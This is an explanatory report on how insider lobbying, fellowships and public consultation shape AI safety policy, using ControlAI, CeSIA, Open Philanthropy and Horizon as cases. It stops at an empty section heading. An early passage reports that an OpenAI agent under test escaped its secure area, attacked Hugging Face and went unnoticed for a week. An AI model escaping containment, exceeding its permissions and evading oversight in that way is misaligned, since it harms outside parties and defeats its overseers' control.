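# Insider influence and public participation in AI safety policy, and how well each works

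## What is the difference between insider work and public participation?

AI safety policy is the set of laws, executive orders, agency rules, international agreements and voluntary commitments that governments use to try to limit the harm AI could do. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, built by a small number of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People outside government try to shape this policy through insider work, public participation and public pressure. Insider work means speaking to officials directly, usually in private, or taking a job inside the institutions that make the policy. Public participation means acting as a member of the public through a formal procedure, such as a consultation or a vote. Public pressure also comes from members of the public, but through marches, campaigns and the press.

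### What the policy covers and who decides it

Most proposals combine a few measures: testing models before release, disclosing what developers know about their dangers, reporting to the government when something goes wrong, and limiting what companies may build or release. In an open letter to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for most of these measures (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further than Congress.

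An episode from July 2026 explains the interest in incident reports. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent under test had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. The agent reportedly spent a week outside its test area before OpenAI noticed, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

Limits on development itself are newer in legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of progress. It would let CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards and testing, enforce limits on how fast companies' models become more capable.

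Authority over these measures is divided. The US president can act by executive order, as Donald Trump did on 2 June 2026 when he asked companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) contrasts this voluntary arrangement with his earlier hands-off approach. The president can also negotiate with companies. In September the leading companies signed an accord with the White House, and the vice president praised cooperating with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord is not legally binding, but on 3 December the chairs of the president's AI task force and the heads of the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according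 to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and until January to meet goals on control standards and board reviews.

Congress could turn such promises into legal duties, but it moves slowly. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would set transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements for developers of advanced AI. By early December, three bills on frontier AI were under consideration, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power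 to block dangerous models. None would preempt, or override, stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues regard that as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The balance differs elsewhere. The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, and the United Kingdom has a government body, the AI Security Institute, that evaluates models. International bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 mostly issue principles and reporting schemes, which depend on national governments for any force.

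### Insider work, public participation and public pressure

Insider work means influencing policy through direct, mostly private contact with officials, or through staff inside the institutions. Think tanks, fellowships and expert advisers work this way. For example, safety advocates with jobs in regulatory bodies championed the EU AI Act's requirements for transparency and red-teaming (testing that tries to provoke a model into harmful behaviour), according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Insider work also includes what people do at convenings, which are invitation-only meetings of officials, companies and experts, such as the White House summit of September 2026.

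Public participation means the formal ways in which people outside government take part in a decision. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public for comments on AI models whose parameters anyone can download. This was a request for information, which an agency issues before it has proposed any rule. The stricter US procedure is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and must consider them before making the rule final. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) recounts that Congress established this procedure in 1946. It applies to agencies that make rules, so a president who negotiates a voluntary agreement with six companies does not have to seek public comment. The choice of policy instrument therefore also determines whether the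 public has a formal way to take part.

Public pressure is informal influence by people outside institutions, through campaigns, protests, polls and press coverage. Michael Trazzi, an activist, went on hunger strike for a week outside the London offices of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He wanted his protest to be harder to ignore than the short one he had attended before. Transformer reported that he and his fellow hunger strikers elsewhere addressed the companies and made no demands of any government. Pressure aimed at companies can affect policy only indirectly, if officials or voters notice it.

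These channels are better sorted by whether their procedures are open to everyone than by who uses them. IAP2 Canada, the national branch of a professional association for people who run consultations, defines the public as all stakeholders "who are not part of the decision-making entity". By that definition, AI companies are members of the public too. Individuals sent about three quarters of the 326 comments in response to the NTIA's call, but 30 came from firms and nine from trade associations. A firm may pursue the same interests by replying to a consultation and by meeting the responsible minister, but only the reply goes through a procedure that is open to everyone else.

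### A briefing in Parliament

The word "insider" combines three distinctions. Contact may be private or visible. The official may belong to the executive, which runs the government, or to the legislature, which makes the law. The person persuading the official may hold a post in the institution or come from outside it. The first option in each pair tends to go with the others, so the typical insider has a government pass and talks quietly to a minister's adviser. A campaign group's briefing of a member of parliament is a good test case because it can be private even though the group is outside the institution and the member belongs to the legislature.

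ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for the foreseeable future. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez, a member of its staff, held more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams, which she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Of these meetings, 140 were first briefings, and in 126 of those she spoke to the parliamentarian in person rather than only to an assistant. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures most of the rest. The group began with no contacts in Parliament. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, but after forty or fifty, supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

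ControlAI's conversations with parliamentarians were private, but their purpose was to win public support. ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a statement that mentions the risk of human extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Staffers and MPs warned at first that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026, and Ahmed put the number above 125 in July. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists supporters' names and invites more lawmakers to add theirs. Insider work can also stay almost entirely private, as with a confidential memo to a minister's adviser.

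The campaign also reached both the legislature and the executive. Most of the people in the meetings were legislators, who can ask questions, speak in debates and vote, but cannot issue orders or direct departments. ControlAI also drafted a full bill with help from parliamentary lawyers, presented it to 10 Downing Street, and says it has briefed the Prime Minister's office. The two branches overlap in Britain, since ministers normally sit in Parliament. One of the campaign's named supporters, Viscount Camrose, is a former minister for AI.

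García Martínez and her colleagues hold no public office, but Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, sits in the House of Lords. Ahmed describes her as the leader of the campaign's push to have superintelligence officially recognized as a security threat. A sitting legislator thus speaks for an outside group in the institution that the group wants to persuade.

ControlAI also added pressure from voters by offering a tool for writing to their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that those emails alone won five to ten supporters, which would be only a small part of the total. García Martínez says messages from constituents had a wider effect, making the subject more prominent for MPs. Both can be true, because an email that doesn't persuade an MP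 to sign may still bring the subject to their attention.

Classifying the act therefore makes more sense than classifying the organisation. A ControlAI briefing is insider work because it is direct, mostly private contact with officials, including elected ones. The emails and newspaper coverage are public pressure. None of the campaign is public participation, because no public body had set up a procedure and asked people to use it.

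### What a public body promises

A body that runs a public participation procedure makes a promise to the public. The best-known scale of these promises is the Spectrum of Public Participation from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2, 2018). It has five levels, each with a goal and a promise.

| Level | What the public body sets out to do | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
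| Inform | Give people balanced and objective information about the problem and the options | To keep them informed |
| Consult | Obtain feedback on its analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and explain how the input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with the public throughout, so that it understands and considers their concerns | To reflect those concerns directly in the options, and explain how the input influenced the decision |
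| Collaborate | Work as a partner of the public on every part of the decision, including the preferred solution | To build the public's advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Place the final decision in the public's hands | To implement what the public decides |

The public body makes the final decision at every level except Empower, but a higher level is not necessarily better. The Australasian branch of IAP2 treats the lower levels as legitimate where time, resources or the degree of public concern justify them, and it puts most weight on whether the body keeps its promise to the public. Collecting comments keeps that promise if the body offered to consult, but not if it said it would "collaborate".

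IAP2 lists fact sheets, websites and open houses among the techniques for the Inform level. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September order fits the format, but the phrase "The Era of Super Intelligence" in its full title is not balanced or objective. The NTIA's call for comments was at the Consult level. Australia went somewhat further in 2023, when its industry department called for written submissions and also held eleven roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants.

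How far governments have let the public participate is debatable. Aaronson and Moreno found that Australia, Colombia and the United States all informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none involved it. Their scale adds two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between Consult and Involve. The official definition of Consult is stricter, because it requires governments to explain how public input influenced the decision. Australia published such an explanation, but Aaronson and Moreno found none from the American or Colombian government, so by the official definition neither of those two fully met the standard for Consult.

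A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Its place on the spectrum depends on what the government promises to do with those recommendations. If the government promises only to read them, the assembly is a form of consultation. If it promises to adopt them as far as possible, the assembly reaches Collaborate. Only a binding vote reaches Empower. The nearest cases in AI are the American local ballots discussed in Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners*, but those ballots concerned data centers, not the safety of AI models.

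Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* points out that the IAP2 spectrum shows participation only at its best and leaves out insincere exercises and broken promises. The spectrum is also being revised. IAP2 (2026) sought practitioners' views on a new version until 17 June, and a working group submitted its recommendations in late July. JPW's *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, reports that Inform would no longer be a level, because one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. The other four levels would become Providing Input, Exploring Together, Designing Together and Delegating Authority. IAP2 had not adopted the change when she wrote.

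Neither version of the scale includes insider work or public pressure. An official who takes a private meeting makes no promise to the rest of the public, and a government facing a protest has not promised to respond. Outsiders can check a consultation against its promise, but they need other evidence to judge insider work and public pressure.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI. It includes a transparency regime and instructs the NTIA to gather public comments.
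- 20 February 2024: The NTIA opens its call for comments on open models, which closes on 27 March.
- 2024: The European Union passes the AI Act. By late 2025 it is preparing to weaken and delay parts of it, as Transformer reports.
- January 2025: Donald Trump returns to office and rescinds Biden's order.
- August 2025: Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, starts up with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.
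- January 2026: Members of the House of Lords raise the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one of them on an international moratorium, according to García Martínez.
- 2 June 2026: Trump asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with new frontier models before release.
- 29 September 2026: After a White House summit, Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and technology companies sign a separate accord, as described by Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
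- November 2026: American voters come out heavily against data centres in local ballots.
- 3 December 2026: The president's task force and the companies set 31 December as the deadline for hiring external safety auditors. In the same week members of Congress put forward two new bills on frontier AI, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

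## How can anyone tell whether a channel changed policy?

A channel changed a policy if the policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so every claim of influence rests on an estimate. In AI policy, the actors mostly estimate their own influence, often from records that only they hold. Political scientists have studied the same problem for decades, on subjects such as taxes and company takeovers, and their results suggest which claims to believe.

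### Agenda, text, adoption and enforcement

A group can influence a policy at one stage and fail at all the others. It changes the agenda if officials take up a subject they would otherwise have ignored. The House of Lords debates on superintelligence are a possible example, because they followed more than a year of briefings by ControlAI. A group changes the text if its work alters the wording of a bill, an order or an agreement. It changes adoption if its work determines whether a measure passes. The last stage is enforcement, which depends on whether anyone inspects companies and penalises those that break the rules.

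Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Eleven AI bills, for example, cleared committee but stalled before reaching the House floor. Similarly, the value of the companies' promise to hire safety auditors depends on what the auditors can see and what happens after a bad report.

How long a change lasts also matters. The people who shaped the transparency rules in Biden's executive order changed policy for less than fifteen months. Legislation is usually harder to reverse, though the EU plans to weaken its AI Act.

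### Why credit is hard to assign

Private work leaves few traces, so outsiders can't tell whether a confidential memo persuaded a minister's adviser or was never opened. The people who do know have reasons to slant their accounts. Advocacy groups need results to show funders and recruits, while officials may prefer to present a decision as their own.

Most decisions also have many people trying to influence them. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues identified 2,221 advocates on 98 issues before the US federal government, an average of 23 per issue. About 40% of them were government officials. A friendly member of Congress who meets a lobbyist often already wants the same policy, so a helpful vote after the meeting is weak evidence that the meeting changed the vote.

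Outside events can determine a policy's fate whatever lobbyists do. Around 2000, nearly 100 groups wanted Congress to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They had money, a former White House counsel as their lobbyist and no organised opponents, and the House passed their bill with only two votes against. The Senate postponed it. Supporters then attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the proposal died in committee. Looking at only the House vote or only the final result would give a misleading picture of the lobbying's influence.

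Events can also make advocates look more effective than they were. After OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, any group that had long asked for incident reporting could expect policymakers to be more receptive, whatever the quality of its earlier work.

### Drafts, dates and comparison groups

The most direct way to check a claim of influence is to compare a text's successive drafts. If a clause appears in a group's memo in March and in the official draft in May, and no earlier draft or rival submission contained it, the group probably supplied the words. But the officials may already have decided to cover the point and only needed wording, in which case the memo changed little besides the phrasing. The method also requires access to the drafts, which ministries and international bodies often keep private.

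A before-and-after comparison needs less access, but it is easier to get wrong. Campaigners in Washington spent a decade asking for federal money to test newborn babies' hearing, using the same basic argument throughout, before Congress put a programme into a much larger bill. Anyone who compared only the months just before and after that bill would have credited the final months of campaigning with the result of ten years' work. A comparison group helps. For example, one could compare British MPs whom ControlAI had briefed with similar MPs it had not yet reached, though MPs who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who decline.

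Advocates often say they changed the terms of a debate. Baumgartner and colleagues checked whether a new way of presenting each of their 98 issues had taken hold by the following Congress. They found four cases, and the new argument displaced the old one in only one of them. But most of the issues were long-standing, and the researchers stressed that they had not studied how issues are first framed. AI safety is a much newer subject in politics, so the terms of its debate may be easier to change.

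### Lobbying resources and outcomes

Researchers can also compare what groups asked for with what they got. Such studies usually include too many dramatic episodes, because these attract the most attention. Baumgartner and colleagues instead chose their issues at random. They sampled organisations from legally required lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue they had dealt with. The answers ranged from trade relations with China to the fees of clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, sorted the advocates into 214 "sides" according to the outcome they wanted, and followed the issues for about four years.

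Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. According to Baumgartner and colleagues' summary of the book, differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors was whether a side was defending existing policy. When advocates of change succeeded, the change tended to be large.

Money looks weak in these results partly because opponents often have it too, and partly because other assets can outweigh it. Banks tried for decades to stop the expansion of credit unions, non-profit lenders owned by their members. Although the banks had many lobbyists and contacts in every congressional district, the credit unions usually won, helped by their small-town image and a federal agency devoted to keeping them in business. Leech, a member of the original team, and Pfaff repeat its conclusion that in most cases the groups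 with the most money were not the most likely to win.

None of this shows that the wealthy lack influence. Earlier lobbying helped produce current policies, so a side that defends them may be benefiting from past wins. The United States has few binding federal rules for frontier AI models, so a company that wants none starts with an advantage. The failure of a safety bill is therefore only weak evidence that the company's lobbyists are effective or that the bill's supporters are ineffective.

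The study also probably undercounts matters that agencies settle alone, even though agencies make much of American AI policy. Its interviewees worked in government relations offices, so most of their issues involved Congress. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, found few studies that directly examine lobbying during agency rulemaking, when officials depend most on the industry's expertise.

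### Whose preferences does policy follow?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published *Testing Theories of American Politics*, probably the best-known study of political inequality in the United States. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Once they accounted for the views of the rich and of interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes hardly helped to predict the outcome. In a reply to critics on the Election Law Blog, they restated their central finding that economic elites and interest groups can shape policy, while less well-off Americans have essentially no influence.

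The influence of the rich is hard to separate from that of middle-income people because the two groups mostly want the same things. Across the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between the two groups' support was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell perfectly together. Gilens and Page put it at 0.78 after correcting for errors common to both estimates. Either way, a statistical model has to rely on the minority of proposals on which the groups differ.

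*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined proposals on which most rich and most middle-income respondents disagreed. The two groups agreed on 1,594 proposals, or 89.6%. Of the remaining 185, the rich got their way on 98 and the middle on 87, a difference that could be due to chance. The rich did somewhat better at bringing about change. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. Victories for the rich did not always move policy to the right. For example, the government allowed access to the abortion pill RU-486, which most rich respondents favoured and most middle-income respondents opposed.

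Both analyses can be correct because they measure different things. Gilens and Page looked at how strongly each group supported a proposal, while Branham and colleagues looked at whether a majority of each group supported it. Even when both majorities agreed, proposals that the rich supported more strongly than the middle class did were about ten percentage points more likely to pass. The rich therefore seem to have an advantage, but a smaller one than the phrase "essentially no influence" implies. The poor did worse than either group, mainly because the middle class and the rich blocked policies the poor wanted.

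For AI policy, the overlap matters more than the exact size of the advantage. If the public, the experts and several companies all favour testing models before release, a law requiring it doesn't show whose influence produced it. A favourable poll followed by such a law therefore isn't proof that public pressure worked. The same caution applies to accusations against industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

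Income is also a poor measure of which channel someone uses. A rich person who answers a survey is not using insider influence, and some groups with little money have excellent access to officials.

### An experiment on access

Donations and access are correlated, but the donations may not cause the access. Donors tend to give to legislators who agree with them, and legislators like to meet people who agree with them, so the correlation could exist even if money bought nothing. Donations may also influence votes without being correlated with them, if donors give mostly to undecided legislators rather than firm allies.

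Random assignment avoids both errors. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the House of Representatives to co-sponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013 the group emailed 191 offices, all of the same party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local supporters. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. It described the supporters to the other offices as constituents.

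Offices that knew about the donations were more likely to offer a meeting with the representative or senior staff, but they were not more likely to agree to a meeting overall. Eight of them (12.5%) offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three (2.4%) of the other offices. With other senior staff included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Of the offices that knew, 51.6% agreed to some kind of meeting, compared with 56.7% of those that didn't.

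The experiment is strong evidence about access but very weak evidence about policy. Only nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. Some of their offices had never answered the emails, and the bill never came to a vote. Kalla and Broockman say that the results reveal little about how contributions affect legislation. The finding about access may not hold everywhere. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, tested how municipalities in five American states handled freedom of information requests and found no evidence that donors had better access. But answering a records request is much less of a burden on a mayor than meeting a stranger for half an hour, so the two experiments do not directly contradict each other.

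An AI campaign group could run a similar test if it had more legislators to brief than time to brief them. It could brief them in random order, then compare how many of those briefed and those still waiting went on to sign a statement or speak in a debate. The method doesn't work when three or four people in a president's office make the decision, because there is nobody to compare them with.

### Why business does better when few people are watching

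Salience is how much voters think about an issue without being prompted. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), Culpepper used it to explain why company managers so often get the rules they want. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern takeovers.

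Learning how takeover law works takes effort, and opposing the managers means a fight. Culpepper argues that politicians have little to gain from either if neither voters nor the media care. Legislators therefore defer to the people who seem to understand the subject, many of whom work for the companies. He regards this deference and the managers' capacity for lobbying, rather than campaign donations, as the real source of their influence. Executive pay is his contrasting case, because voters do get angry about it. His concluding chapter states the general rule that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

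Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, qualified the argument a decade later. The public can attend to only a few issues at once, so media coverage determines where voters act as a check. Business can still win a highly publicized fight if it is united, as it did when Swiss business associations persuaded the press that a proposed inheritance tax would put small firms out of business. Powerful Danish trade unions also benefit from negotiations that few people follow. Media coverage restrains business less when people of different parties no longer see the same news.

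Most people can favour AI regulation when polled and still give the issue very little attention. If the argument holds, insider work should achieve most on obscure matters, such as the wording of a reporting form, and public pressure on matters that voters already raise themselves, such as a data centre next door. A fair comparison of the two channels would have to use issues of similar visibility. The surveys behind Gilens and Page's study can't provide one, because pollsters seldom ask about obscure issues. By Culpepper's reasoning, AI safety experts might benefit from low public attention as the Danish unions do, but he did not study groups like theirs, and companies have far more experts to send.

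### How much credit can CeSIA take?

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) advises ministries and international bodies. It says about 70% of its work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker. In mid-2026 one of its co-founders published a defence of such work. He opened with a list of important outcomes in AI governance, credited them to insiders, and said CeSIA had taken part in some of them.

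A critic who works closely with French AI organisations replied that CeSIA's actions were unlikely to have caused these outcomes. The co-founder accepted much of the criticism. He added a statement that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the rooms in question, and said he had listed the outcomes only to show that invisible work matters. He kept four claims: amendments to the Hiroshima AI Process, a section of a UNESCO draft on red lines for AI, a video by the French online journalist Hugo Décrypte, and an opinion poll. He said all four were, or soon would be, publicly verifiable.

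CeSIA's claims concern different stages of policy. The Hiroshima process is a reporting scheme, begun by the G7 and run by the OECD, in which companies publish answers to a questionnaire. CeSIA says that it secured new questions on protection for whistleblowers and on the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable. Earlier versions of the questionnaire could largely confirm this, but they would not show whether any company now treats its whistleblowers better. The UNESCO section is also text, but in a draft. The video and the poll are only means of influence. The poll found French respondents nine to one in favour of red lines, and CeSIA uses it to assure advisers that they can back a measure without political risk. The poll will have changed policy only if an adviser acts on that assurance.

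One of CeSIA's main measures of its success is how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials tend to cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that CeSIA has adapted to them. The same problem arises with donors, who also choose people who agree with them. Tran and colleagues point to another reason for caution in Love's study of 854 American federal rules, where about two thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text.

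A colleague of the co-founder suggested that outside pressure had created the conditions that let insiders act. The co-founder partly agreed, saying that English-language press coverage of AI risk had created many opportunities but that someone still had to act on them. If both outside pressure and insider work were necessary, each side can truthfully say that the outcome would not have happened without it, and there is no correct way to divide the credit. The co-founder had also cut a line from an earlier draft that said the public had no power. He now gave child safety as a counterexample. Several governments put it at the top of their work on AI, and he attributed this mainly to public concern rather than to expert advice.

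The critic was largely satisfied about the credit but still objected that bad private advice isn't corrected in the way that bad public campaigns are. A public campaign that goes badly attracts criticism and loses its reputation, so its organisers have reason to improve. In a government where only three or four people decide on AI, one clumsy group could make them unwilling to listen to any other, and the other groups might never find out why.

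## How do think tanks, fellowships and private meetings carry influence?

Insider work starts long before any meeting, with funding for the specialists whom officials will later consult. In the United States, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has paid for much of this work in AI safety. It supports think tanks and training courses that produce specialists, and it helped create a fellowship programme that places some of them in government offices, where they brief and advise officials and draft documents. Most stay in policy work afterwards, so people who trained or worked with them have a contact in government.

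### From a grant to a research post

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes the aims of its grants, which included better training and advice for governments and finding capable people with a passion for making "transformative" AI turn out well for everyone. Transformative AI means AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Neither of these aims commits anyone to a particular law, but the second favours people who already think the outcome is in doubt.

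In 2019 the funder committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, according to a copy of the grant page on Granted AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the funder's support at $97 million between 2019 and 2021, when CSET had almost no other source of money. A grant of that size lets a new centre hire researchers before it has any results to show other donors. Officials also already knew CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

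Matheny left CSET for senior posts at the White House, which he held from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became head of RAND, a much older policy research institute. Open Philanthropy, which had also funded CSET, gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, citing his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. He used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October 2023, part of it for a new centre on China. The same programme officer, Luke Muehlhauser, investigated the CSET grant and recommended both gifts to RAND.

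A donor who makes a discretionary gift trusts a person to choose the projects, so it is difficult to trace a later policy back to the donor's wishes. Other grants were more specific. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million over three years from September 2025 for Canary, a RAND project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and shares the results with policymakers.

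Some of the training is for people already in government. Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, about $2 million over two years to teach congressional staff about AI. Newcomers can join programs such as GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, where they spend three months on a research project under an expert's guidance and meet people who work in the field.

### The Horizon fellowship

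The main route from this network into government grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who was recruiting for the centre in 2019, found many applicants who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted a programme that would train the technical people in policy.

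Open Philanthropy agreed to try the idea under its own name, with Zwetsloot in charge. It recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort and named 15 people in the first class, so the cost was roughly $190,000 per fellow. Zwetsloot then turned the programme into a separate charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's latest call for applicants. Candidates answer written questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid test. Those who succeed train part-time from January to March, mostly online, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos for it. In April and May they approach the offices they would like to join, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. They usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host office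 directs and supervises all their work.

Horizon opened a second programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, in 2026 to meet more urgent needs. It sends experienced people to executive branch offices to work on AI security (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*).

| Post | Typical experience | Base salary | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
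| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 and up | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | $170,000 to $200,000 and up | Executive branch |
| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | $250,000 and up | Executive branch |

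In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that he did not want to set pay so high that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The top rates seem to conflict with that aim, although the Rapid Response programme is for established professionals whom the government needs immediately.

The fellowship has grown quickly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had made more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. By July, Horizon said it had more than 100 fellows and alumni. It said that over 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and the Department of War. That figure is weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because Horizon selects people who want careers in public service and might have gone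 into policy anyway.

The donor adviser Founders Pledge assessed Horizon favourably in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written when the total was just over 50, but also judged it too early to measure the effect on careers with confidence.

Congressional offices have good reason to accept the help. No member of the House of Representatives appears to directly employ anyone who works only on AI, according to Irwin (2026), writing in Transformer. Members' own staff usually handle AI alongside several other subjects. They get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff, whose briefings they adapt to the member's priorities. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is recruiting his own AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He sits on none of the committees that have both AI specialists and power over major AI bills.

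Horizon says it takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Early fellows' work included subjects far from frontier AI, such as free COVID tests and technology infrastructure in Africa. But a funder can have an effect without giving instructions. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy, in which outsiders supply labour and information to legislators who already share their aims. A specialist who is free to the office works in much the same way. An office with an AI expert can do more on AI, and the expert's own view of what matters will probably affect which problems the member considers.

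Horizon's money now comes from more sources, though some cannot be identified. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The next three largest amounts came from National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. All three manage money for other donors, whom the filings do not name.

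### Who sat where in October 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were running the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, an influential member of the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

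Lazzaro called this influence covert, although Open Philanthropy had published the names and placements of its first class of fellows on its website, where few voters would have looked. The findings are good evidence of access, since several fellows worked for the senators most likely to write an AI law, but they are much weaker evidence of what the fellows did in their jobs.

A case from energy policy better illustrates what a fellow can do. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society, which promotes nuclear technology, paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee. He wrote on the society's blog that he had helped to advance a major energy bill and several amendments, and a senator thanked him by name when the bill passed the Senate. He later joined the committee's permanent staff, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation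 by the watchdog group POGO. The bill never became law, but he was still working for the committee when it took up the next one.

### The legal arrangements

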